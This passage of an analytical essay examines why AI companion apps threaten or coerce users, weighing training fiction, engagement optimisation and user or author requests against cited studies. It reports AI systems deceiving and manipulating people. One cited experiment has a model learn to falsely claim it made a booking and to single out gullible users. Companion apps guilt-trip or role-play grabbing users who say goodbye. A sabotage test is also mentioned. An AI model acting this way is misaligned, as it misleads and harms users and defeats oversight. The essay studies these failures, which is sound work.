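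Removing text from the training data tests its effect more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained several small models, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI seeking power or survival.

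| Text about AI in pretraining | Harmful choices, main questions | Harmful choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The researchers based the extra text on the main questions and wrote none for the situations in the held-out questions. The extra text made up about 1% of the training data, so a small share of a dataset can have a large effect.

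The results support the fiction explanation only in part. Removing text about AI reduced harmful choices, but the removed text included news and research as well as stories, and more than half of the harmful choices remained. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none on the held-out questions. After fine-tuning, the model with extra bad examples made fewer harmful choices than the unaltered one. The unaltered model chose the harmful option 45% of the time, while random choice would do so 50% of the time, so its result is weak evidence that it had learned a preference for harmful options.

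Both experiments concern stories about AIs, so they are relevant to a companion that presents itself as an AI and claims to be watching through the phone's camera. But most role-play characters are human, and a jealous boyfriend's threats would come more from romance novels than from stories about AIs.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fills some of this gap. Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In 100 of the stories, the person asking starts to insult the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. All the characters were human. The researchers then had the model chat with simulated users about topics the stories had not covered. It gave harmful advice in 16% of the chats in which the user insulted it, and in none of those in which the user stayed polite. A version fine-tuned without the 100 stories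 gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9% of the time.

The model learned from third-person stories to retaliate when insulted, and did so in ordinary second-person conversation, which is the kind of pattern the fiction explanation requires. Narration alone could have a similar effect. In another set of stories, only a helper's body language hinted that they disliked working on spreadsheets. After training on these stories, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 66% after training on stories whose body language suggested the opposite. A novel's description of a lover's white knuckles may therefore influence a model even if the lover's words are kind.

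However, the stories came late in training and were written to isolate one habit. In pretraining, a possessive hero is one of an enormous number of characters the model learns from. None of these experiments removed romance or fan fiction from a companion's training data and then counted the threats the companion still made.

### Why general assistants seldom threaten

General assistants such as ChatGPT learn from much the same web pages and books as AI companions, yet they seldom threaten people in ordinary use. Fiction in the training data is therefore not enough by itself to produce threats.

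The usual answer is that fine-tuning makes such lines unlikely. That is plausible, but it concedes that fiction can explain where a model learned to write threats, not why one product writes more of them than another. Other developers turn the open models that Character.AI builds on into polite assistants. When two products share a pretrained model and only one threatens its users, the difference must come from something added later.

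Safety training also seems to make models worse at playing villains. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested this with 800 characters from existing stories, divided equally into moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Each model got a description of the character and the scene, with instructions to play the part like an expert actor. Another model then listed every way in which the performance departed from the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

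S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the sum of these ratings, Dₘ is the worst single one and T is the number of times the character speaks. A villain who speaks four times and has two lapses, rated 3 and 1, scores 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

On average, the models scored 3.21 when playing paragons, 3.14 as flawed but good characters, 2.71 as egoists and 2.62 as villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not malicious. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and note that Anthropic's models did poorly as villains despite ranking near the top as general chatbots. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 models at playing villains.

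The drop is real but modest, since the gap between paragons and villains is roughly one extra point of lapses per character. Its cause is uncertain because the researchers did not compare any model before and after safety training. The two models that ranked below Claude Opus 4.1 were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, neither from Anthropic. Paragons described as loyal drew slightly heavier penalties on average than villains described as manipulative, so villainous traits were not uniquely hard to play.

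A model that plays villains badly is not necessarily harmless. In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a cold and suspicious king. A version of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match. Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool", and he shoved and grabbed her and threatened to send her back "in pieces". The raters marked the performance down because both characters are supposed to be subtle. A model that has trouble with guile may resort to open threats, which are easier to write and possibly more frightening to the user who receives them.

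### What a character description can bring back

Defenders of the fiction explanation can reply that fine-tuning only suppresses a threatening voice, and that the right description brings it back. Anthropic's researchers hold a more general version of this idea, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training refines one of them, the assistant. If the other characters remain available, a prompt like "You are a ruthless mafia boss" might be enough to bring one out.

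The best evidence comes from another experiment in *Story Imprinting*. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories with two kinds of helper. When told not to do something, the polite helpers abruptly started talking about bees, and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers swapped the animals in half of the runs, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats, the fine-tuned model copied the polite helpers' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive helpers' habit about 10% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to be dismissive before the conversation began, the model mostly copied the dismissive helpers instead, even though the instruction mentioned no animals.

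A character description works like that instruction. An author who describes a character only as "cold, possessive, rich" may also get the threats that cold, possessive, rich men make in novels. Lee and Joseph could link about one in four Character.AI characters to a particular book, game, celebrity or other fandom. A model may well have learned from thousands of fan stories about the same person, so the name alone may be enough to produce threats. This could explain why a character makes threats that its author never asked for.

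*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that giving a model a negative character can make its output considerably more toxic, while giving it a positive one protects only a little. Kutasov and colleagues found that even a neutral change, giving the AI in the scene a name other than Claude, made Claude Sonnet 4 behave worse in a test about sabotaging research. They suspect that the new name detached the model from the character that safety training had shaped. This could also happen with AI companions, since they nearly always have a different name from the underlying model.

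Some character descriptions explicitly require threatening behavior, so the model doesn't have to infer it. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models stick to their assigned roles, includes an undead king named Lord Malachar. The model is instructed to stay threatening and contemptuous throughout and to reject any offer of friendship. If a model playing such a character threatens the user, it is following instructions, and fiction in the training data has supplied only the style.

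The reply is weaker when no one has described a menacing character. Replika was usually a friendly companion, yet it narrated shooting a user who had only fallen to the ground. The fiction explanation may not need a description in this case. Replika's early models had probably had far less safety training than current ones, so there was less training for a description to undo. A fall written between asterisks could have been enough to suggest an action scene, where people who fall have often been shot.

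## The view that the threats come from optimising for engagement

Companies that run AI companions earn more when people use them longer and more often, because they can show more advertising and regular users are more likely to subscribe. According to the engagement explanation, this incentive is enough to produce threats. If menacing replies keep users talking, a company that rewards replies for keeping users talking will get more menacing ones, even if nobody at the company has read any of them.

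Optimising for engagement could lead to threats in three ways. A company can train its model on engagement signals, such as whether the user answered. It can try several versions and keep the one that brings the most people back. It can also write jealousy or clinginess into a character on purpose. The first two can produce the behaviour without anyone wanting it.

More engagement does not always mean more profit, because every reply costs money to generate. Character.AI's users spent long hours on it, but Rijo reported that the company was losing $8 million a month even with $2.5 million in monthly advertising sales. The incentive to prolong conversations is strongest where extra messages lead directly to a payment, as they did for the young woman whose quarrels with her AI boyfriend used up her free messages.

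### How companions answer a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the company would usually earn more if they stayed. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations on Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. The most engaged users were the most likely to say goodbye: longer conversations contained a farewell more often, and more than half of the longest ones did.

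The researchers then audited six apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and send a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% |
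| Replika | 62 | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

Leaving out Flourish, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, or 37.4%. The most common kind, 34.22% of the manipulative replies, made the user feel they were going too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Another 21.12% implied that leaving would hurt the companion, 19.79% pressed the user to answer a question, 15.51% hinted at something worth staying for, and 3.21% carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. Coercive restraint, such as narrated grabbing, made up 13.37%. (The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under two headings.)

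The 37.4% figure therefore mostly covers behaviour milder than coercion, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend at the door might well say without manipulating anyone. Coercive restraint made up about 50 replies, or 5% of all goodbyes on the five apps. That is still a lot, since at that rate someone who said goodbye to a companion once a day would have it try to stop them by force about every three weeks.

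GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations, although the abstract describes these as "real farewells". On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, which may have affected the rates.

De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative replies in a sample of 200 from Flourish, and they take this as a sign that a company's aims shape how its companion behaves. A sample of that size could contain no cases even if the true rate were as high as 1.5%, but that is still far below the rates for the other apps. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. But it also offers a single supportive companion, while PolyBuzz and Talkie offer a huge number of characters, many with a story attached. Replika is a closer comparison because it also offers a single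 supportive companion, and 31% of its replies were manipulative. The difference between Flourish and Replika fits the engagement explanation, although the two apps also run on different models with different training.

### What the replies do to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. The coercive reply described Jessie grabbing the participant by the arm and saying, "No, you're not going." Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to 10 minutes.

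In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange that ended in one of these replies or in a neutral "Okay. That's all for now." They then rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table compares the two experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intent to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
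| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |

Coercive restraint did keep people talking, though only for about 47 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye. Simply arousing their curiosity worked much better.

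Most participants who wrote back after the grab did not resume the conversation. The researchers read 250 chats in which the participant had written back, 50 for each of the five manipulative replies. Across all five, 75% of these participants said again that they were leaving. After the grab, 33% objected, including one who asked, "Are you threatening me?" Another 44% were polite, and one of them offered to talk again that evening. Only 13% seemed curious. After the curiosity hook, every participant who wrote back was curious and 4% objected.

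Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Anger statistically accounted for part of the increase in messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not for the increase in time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after they finished chatting, so arguing with Jessie may have caused some of the anger.

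The lack of guilt may not hold in longer relationships. Nobody had known Jessie for more than 15 minutes, whereas a person who has confided in a companion for two years might feel very guilty about leaving it. In another experiment, the curiosity hook worked equally well after five minutes and after 15, but the researchers did not repeat this test with coercive restraint.

### Which measure would reward coercion

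These results fit poorly with the engagement explanation. Grabbing the user raised intent to quit from 45.6 to 73.8, and willingness to criticise the app to others from 35.5 to 67.3. The curiosity hook had no detectable effect on either, though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that wanted loyal customers and was good at keeping them should end up with companions that use curiosity hooks rather than ones that restrain users who try to leave.

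The intent-to-quit figures have their own weakness, because people were judging one line from a fictional company's app, with no history with the character and no story in which a grab might make sense. But some participants in the Jessie experiment reacted just as badly to a conversation they had taken part in. One wrote on Reddit that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her.

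If the figures are roughly right, coercion succeeds only by a short-term measure of engagement. A company that counts the next few messages would record the role-played grab as a success, because even objections like "Are you threatening me?" count as messages, but it would probably record a failure if it checked who was still using the app a month later.

Chai's researchers showed how different these measures can be. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, on data from past conversations. They labelled each reply by what the user did next:

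y = 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and y = 0 otherwise

With K = 1, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered at all, however angrily. The app then generated four replies to each message and showed the user the highest-scoring one. The best version made conversations up to 70% longer.

The researchers also trained a reward model on a different signal, whether the user had pressed the button that asks for another reply. They compared the versions in an A/B test, which assigns users to versions at random.

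| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations but kept the fewest users. The button lets users reject a reply without leaving, and some would presumably use it on a threat. Coercion would therefore be most likely at a company that trained on continuation alone and judged the result by conversation length. The version of Chai's system that kept the most users also treated use of the button as a signal of dislike.

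Coercion might also survive because a company optimises only a little. Suppose that each possible reply to a goodbye has a 90% chance of being plain, a 5% chance of being a grab and a 5% chance of being a curiosity hook, which is close to the audit's figures for grabs and hooks. Suppose too that the reward model always scores hooks highest and plain goodbyes lowest, matching the message counts in the Jessie experiment. The user sees a grab if none of the N candidates is a hook and at least one is a grab:

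P(grab) = 0.95ᴺ − 0.90ᴺ

The rate of coercion is 5% with a single candidate, 16% with four (the number Chai used) and 25% with 16. With 64 candidates it falls to 4%, because one of them is nearly always a hook. Mild selection for replies can thus triple the rate of coercion, while strong selection almost replaces coercion with hooks, which are more effective.

Chai's method also depended on fiction. Irvine and colleagues started with a model fine-tuned on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had led to "bland and uninteresting responses". The novels could supply dramatic lines and the reward model could then pick out the ones that got a reply, so in this case the fiction and engagement explanations describe two steps of the same process.

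Yet Chai, which has the best-documented engagement training of the five commercial apps, had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes. The audit came two years after the paper, and Chai may have changed its methods by then. It is also impossible to tell whether PolyBuzz or Talkie optimises harder, because companion platforms rarely disclose what they reward in training (*When Chatbots Accommodate*, 2026).

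### Manipulation learned from ratings

A model can learn to manipulate people without being told to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Simulated users rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on the ratings and repeated the process.

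Within a few rounds, the model began to behave badly. In one setting, the tool it used to book travel failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to falsely say it had made the booking, or to question whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather. In another, it learned to encourage simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because these clients rewarded it for doing so.

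The model could also learn whom to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated clients were gullible, it learned to identify them from cues and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Adding safety examples to the training helped only a little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. An audit like the one of the companion apps, with a generic user who chats for four messages, could easily miss behaviour aimed at a small minority.

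However, Williams and colleagues chose what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows what could happen if such users exist. The model learned flattery, encouragement and lies because those earned good ratings. Users are more likely to reply to a threat than to give it a thumbs-up. Training on ratings would teach a companion to threaten people only if enough of them liked the threats.

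### Newer systems that learned to please

Meta has since described a much larger version of this kind of training in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 successive versions of the model behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict what users would do, including whether they would continue within 10 minutes, which is almost the same signal Chai used.

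The team decided not to use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, where a model repeatedly adjusts itself to score higher, because the model could learn to exploit them. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and "have a good night" are common. A model trained to get thumbs-ups would therefore learn to be pleasant when users say goodbye, not to coerce them into staying. The team still used the predictions in a smaller role, to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

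Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, so at Meta, engagement and warmth rose together. The 12 features of replies that Nie and colleagues tracked did not include a count of threats, so a small number of threats could have persisted while the average tone improved. The model also broke its character descriptions less often, in 5.8% of tested replies by the eighth version compared with 26.6% in the second. That would make any character, including a cruel one, behave more consistently as described, within the limits of Meta's safety filters.

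Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash, tried to train for return visits more directly. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as agreeing, complaining or coming back within a few days. They then continued 1,500 real conversations with a simulated user, using different combinations of these predictions to choose each of the chatbot's replies.

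Choosing replies by the chance of a return visit raised predicted retention, the share of users expected to come back, by less than half as much as using a mixture of 26 signals. One reply rarely makes much difference to whether someone returns days later, so the candidate replies scored about the same. Choosing replies only by whether the user would agree produced 95% of the mixture's gain. Rewarding long messages from users drew out more distress and lowered predicted retention by about one percentage point.

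Training for retention may therefore do little to encourage or discourage threats from a companion. A single threat has too little effect on whether the user returns the next week for the training to detect it. The user's agreement is much easier to learn from because it appears in the next message. But Ash is a supportive chatbot, so its candidate replies probably included very few threats that training could reinforce. A model playing a possessive vampire would produce more.

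### Keeping the version people come back to

Choosing between finished models is a cruder kind of optimisation. The best-known example involves ChatGPT, a general assistant. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In March 2025, it reports, OpenAI's leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

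According to The Decoder's summary of the report, OpenAI had come to judge ChatGPT largely by how many users returned each day and each week. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about a new version that spring. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept returning. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and called it "overly flattering or agreeable".

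This is good evidence that a company can choose a model for its return rate over the objections of its staff. But the result was flattery, as with Ash. If coercion drives people away, the same test would probably count against a menacing model.

A threatening model could still win an A/B test, because the test compares whole products. Suppose a new version is funnier, remembers more and grabs the user at 5% of goodbyes. If people like the jokes and the memory enough, the new version will beat the old one, even with the grabbing. Coercion can survive this kind of selection even if it hurts the company's results, as long as the improvements that arrive with it outweigh the harm and nobody at the company checks for it separately.

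### Jealousy written into the character

The clearest evidence of intent comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which released companions in its Grok app in July 2025, including an animated girlfriend called Ani. Grok's website later exposed the instructions for several of its characters, including Ani, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. A copy posted online, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, tells the model that it is the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship and expects undivided adoration, and includes the lines "You are EXTREMELY JEALOUS. If you feel jealous you shout expletives!!!" MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* also quotes the word "codependent" from xAI's instructions.

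If Ani swears at a user for mentioning another woman, it is enough explanation that the company asked for that behaviour in writing, without appealing to novels or a reward model.

xAI was also trying hard to increase use. People interviewed for The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* said that Musk had promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting, and that the companions were part of the push for popularity. Ani has an "affection system", in which the user's choices affect whether she blushes or sends a heart, as Euronews (2025) reported. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Grok's companions reward daily use with "streaks" that unlock clothing, and that the app sends notifications to continue sexual scenes.

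These reports show that xAI wanted people to spend longer with Grok and that it deliberately made Ani jealous, but they don't show that it made her jealous for that reason. A jealous girlfriend is a stock character in anime, and xAI may have expected some users to enjoy her. The quoted instructions also don't tell Ani to threaten anyone or stop them from leaving, although a model told to be "extremely jealous" could easily end up doing so.

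In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) suggest that designers may also give a companion apparent feelings and desires to make it believable. A companion that seems to need the user will seem to mind when the user leaves, even if its designers never look at retention figures. The researchers present this as one of several possible causes, alongside engagement optimisation and training data, and describe their causal claims as hypotheses to test.

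### What the companies' own records might show

Most companion apps have no public documents comparable to xAI's instructions or Meta's paper. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the manipulative goodbyes came from optimisation, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning, or whether the designers even knew about them.

Lawsuits and regulators can force companies to hand over internal records, but the records made public so far concern safety more than engagement. According to Bot Mutiny, state attorneys general alleged in a notice filed in Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company had marketed its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If true, this would show that the company knew about the risks, but not that it had trained its chatbots to keep people using them.

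To show that, the states would need more specific records, such as the signals the company used to reward replies, or test results showing that a more coercive version kept more users, along with evidence that the company released it anyway. Some of this material may soon be sold or licensed. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company was offering its models and training datasets along with the old chats. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models, a question the attorneys general had raised in a filing on November 20. They were concerned about whether the company had a right to the data, but records of how it built the models could also help show what it had trained its characters to do.

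## The view that users and character authors ask for the threats

AI companions sometimes threaten users because someone asked for a character who would. For example, an author publishes a character who is a ruthless mafia boss, a user chooses him over thousands of gentler characters and plays his hostage, and the model writes what such a man would say. On this view, the threat is part of a story that people wanted, and the model is working as intended.

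The request for threats can come from the user, the character's author, or a company that writes its own characters. Who made the request matters because a user who picks a character may not want everything the author wrote into it.

### The appeal of a dangerous lover

Captors and crime bosses were romantic heroes in fiction long before chatbots existed. Kieserman and colleagues point to the fantasy novel *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which retells the old story of a woman who falls in love with her captor, and to the growing number of romances about organised crime. They suspect that the kidnapper characters on Character.AI come from books like these. One character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had drawn nearly 134 million message exchanges.

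In several of the quoted descriptions, the man is dangerous to everyone except the user. One reads "Violent to everyone but you." Another, with 38 million exchanges, describes a man who can be harsh but is much nicer to "you", and who would kill for "you". Other character authors make the hostility an obstacle. In one description, the character is abusive and hates "you" until "you" find a way to make him fall in love. Lee and Joseph found the same plot in many greetings, where the user has to win the affection of a cold or toxic boyfriend.

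These fantasies call for different behaviour. A man who is violent to everyone except the user should never threaten her, and if he does, the model has portrayed him wrongly. A man who starts out hating the user may well threaten her in the first scene, but he is supposed to change as the story goes on. A user could enjoy either plot without wanting a companion who still threatens her 200 messages later.

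Some people also value the control that role-play gives them. One Reddit user described using role-play to replay situations that had previously set off mental health episodes, because nobody could get hurt. A frightening line might be useful to that person as long as they controlled the scene.

### What the popular characters have in common

To see what authors write, Kieserman and colleagues analysed 2,468 of the 5.76 million character descriptions they had collected. They took the 1,000 English-language characters with the most message exchanges and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, 1,468 in all after removing duplicates, and compared them with a random sample of 1,000. Their coders agreed well (kappa = 0.82) but found power imbalance harder to judge than unhealthy attachment.

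If a is the share of popular characters with some feature and b is its share in the random sample, then a character with the feature is

R = (a / b) ÷ ((1 − a) / (1 − b))

times as likely to be among the most popular as a character without it. For violence or abuse, R is (0.22 / 0.12) ÷ (0.78 / 0.88), or about 2.1. The last column of the table gives R for each feature.

| Feature of the description | Most popular | Random sample | R |
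|---|---|---|---|
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% | 2.8 |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% | 2.1 |
| Power imbalance | 26% | 16% | 1.8 |
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% | 1.6 |
| School setting | 20% | 14% | 1.5 |
| High-stakes situation | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Character from an existing book, game or other fandom | 39% | 57% | 0.5 |

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the cause of a 10-point gap in violence. Users choose among the characters that authors publish, so the gap suggests that many users like violent or possessive ones. The popular sample also better reflects what people encounter, because 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's collection accounted for more than 80% of all interactions.

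However, the gap could also arise because popular characters seem to have fuller descriptions, which give coders more chances to find violence. These descriptions are more likely to state an age (23% against 16%) and an ethnicity (16% against 10%), and users probably do not choose a character because its description mentions ethnicity. Mentions of ethnicity are 1.6 times as common among popular characters, not far below the 1.8 for violence, so fuller descriptions could account for much of the gap.

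Romance explains less of the higher share of violence among popular characters. Popular characters are more often romantic, and romantic characters may more often be violent. But even if every violent character were romantic, the larger share of romantic characters would raise the share of violent ones only from 12% to about 15%.

Character.AI can also make characters popular by featuring them on its home page. A high message count doesn't prove that people enjoyed the violence, because angry replies count too. Upvotes are a better sign of enjoyment. One popular character, a boyfriend who yells at and slaps "you" in his greeting, had about 350 upvotes per million exchanges, compared with roughly 440 for a typical popular character. His users seem to have liked him almost as much, though some may have liked the rest of the story and put up with the slapping.

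The violence category also covers much more than threats against the user. It includes a "war crazy tyrant", a man who would kill for the user, and a father who curses at the character in his backstory. Kieserman and colleagues say that characters were more often violent towards users than the other way round, but they don't count those descriptions separately. Some descriptions in the attachment category are closer to coercion. One is of a possessive boyfriend who "Never lets you leave the apartment", which is in effect a written request for a character who confines the user.

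The request explanation does not easily explain the result for high-stakes situations, which the researchers define as scenes that rely on coercion or a lack of agency, such as a kidnapping. These scenes were no more common among popular characters than in the random sample. The category is only a rough measure of demand for coercion, because it also includes milder scenes, such as two people who have to share a bed. But if users were seeking out scenes in which they have no choice, one would expect the category to be at least a little more common among popular characters.

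### Casting the user as the weaker party

Lee and Joseph studied 2,135,118 English greetings, which they collected between July 2024 and January 2025. Of the ten most-used characters they found, four open with an insult or a hint of menace. Sukuna, a villain from the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, has 333 million interactions and begins, "Bow down before me, you fool." Alice the Bully shoves past the user and calls them a dweeb. (A polite psychologist also made the top ten.)

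Two graduate students who did not know the study's purpose each rated 300 random greetings. The user was less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of the ratings and more powerful in 16.8%. The rest were about equal or unclear. The user also came across as more feminine in 33.3% of the ratings and less feminine in 9.7%.

The researchers then used software to compare the phrases that follow "you are" in the greetings with those that follow "he is", "she is" or a character's name. They rated each phrase from weak to strong, based on how people use the words in other text. The phrases most typical of users were weaker on average than those most typical of characters. The greetings tended to describe characters as "cold", "rude" or bullies, while they might describe the user as "alone" or "a new student".

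Giving the user a weak role can lead to threats that no one explicitly requested. In one greeting quoted by Kieserman and colleagues, with 27 million exchanges, the mafia has seized "you" over a large debt. The author has set up a scene with a captor, a captive and a motive, so if the user types "I want to go home", the obvious next line is a refusal with a threat.

But most weak roles are harmless. A new student has less power than a teacher, for example, but the role doesn't require threats. The students also rated greetings regardless of their popularity, so the ratings show what authors write rather than what users prefer. When Lee and Joseph grouped greetings by theme, the most popular romantic theme was the school crush, in which both people are typically shy. Relationship drama with a boyfriend or husband was popular too, but those men ranged from supportive to abusive. The grouping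 was rough. Human readers agreed with the software's choice of theme 69% of the time, and the grouping left out greetings longer than 500 letters.

### What users complain about, and whom they blame

Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from seven Reddit forums whose members use Character.AI. Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much, although the researchers did not publish counts. Users were annoyed that filters cut off replies halfway through or just as a scene was building, and some shared ways to get around them.

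Users of other chatbots also want sexual content. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relayed a report that such uses made up "well over half" of the traffic of Grok, xAI's chatbot. But users who want more sexual content do not necessarily want more threats. One Character.AI user complained that a character proposed marriage after a single compliment, when they had wanted her to fall in love slowly. Another posted a chat that described coercive sexual behaviour and warned that others might find it as upsetting as they had. Frightened users may also have left the platform, while those who wanted more stayed and complained about the filters.

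Forum users disagreed about who was to blame for unpleasant replies. Some blamed the company, and others blamed authors who did not know how to write a character. When someone shared an aggressive reply, another user asked what that person had done to provoke it. Several people believed the characters were learning bad behavior from other users' chats.

Some character authors accepted the blame and took their characters offline to rework them. Others added disclaimers to the greeting saying they did not fully control what the character might say. Those disclaimers count against the view that users and authors ask for the threats, since an author has no reason to warn people about a model that only follows the character description.

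Character.AI screened descriptions for slurs and profanity, but a keyword filter won't catch a word like "possessive". The screening also missed a character described as a "pedophile", which was still there several months after the researchers reported it. Another company will soon be responsible for dealing with such descriptions. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform in the bankruptcy auction with a bid of over $32 million and will keep it running.

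### Characters that companies write

When a company writes the character, users have less say in what they get. The best-documented case is Ani, the girlfriend character in xAI's Grok app. On July 14, 2025, the day Elon Musk announced Ani, an X user posted what they said were her instructions, according to Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion*. The Washington Post later obtained and verified source code from Grok's website. The code calls for extreme jealousy and describes Ani as "possessive of the user".

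The Post also obtained the instructions for xAI's other companions. One instruction was to leave users "wanting more right now", and another was to revive a stalled conversation with a fun question or a story. xAI asked for both emotional intensity and longer conversations in the same set of documents, so the request and engagement explanations overlap here.

Conger (2025), in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, described a user named Carlos, who worked in tech and had been talking to Ani four or five times a day, often about sex. When he told her that he was married and no longer wanted their conversations to be intimate, she swore at him and expressed jealousy. "She just went berserk on me," he said. Pointing out that she was an AI companion and this was real life did not help. He deleted his chat history that August.

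Carlos did not report a threat, but Ani's outburst closely matches her instructions, which told the model to shout expletives when jealous. He had chosen Ani and enjoyed at least part of the character, but it was xAI that requested the jealousy, and he encountered it when he asked for something different.

A companion may stop following even its company's own description partway through a conversation. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reported that Good Rudi, a companion for teenagers, began to answer in the voices of the adult companions during long chats and gave teenagers access to erotic role-play. The company presumably did not ask for this in Good Rudi's description.

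It is unclear whether the instructions telling Ani to be jealous are still in use. xAI did not respond when Conger and The Washington Post asked about its chatbots. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which calls itself SpaceXSI in its *Terms of Service* (2026).

### When the request does not explain the reply

Kieserman and colleagues studied character descriptions rather than conversations, and they leave open whether violent descriptions produce violent chatbots. In their test of characters' ages, a researcher asked one character how old it was, and the conversation quickly took on intimate undertones. If a model's replies can stray this far from a user's question, they could also introduce threats into a romantic role-play.

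Users may also not know what they have chosen. A tagline can be only 50 characters long, and the definition may be private. Authors can have the model rewrite the greeting for each new chat, in which case the user never sees the original. The young woman whose companion threatened suicide had not read the book he came from. Private definitions can't be the usual problem, though, because so few characters have any definition.

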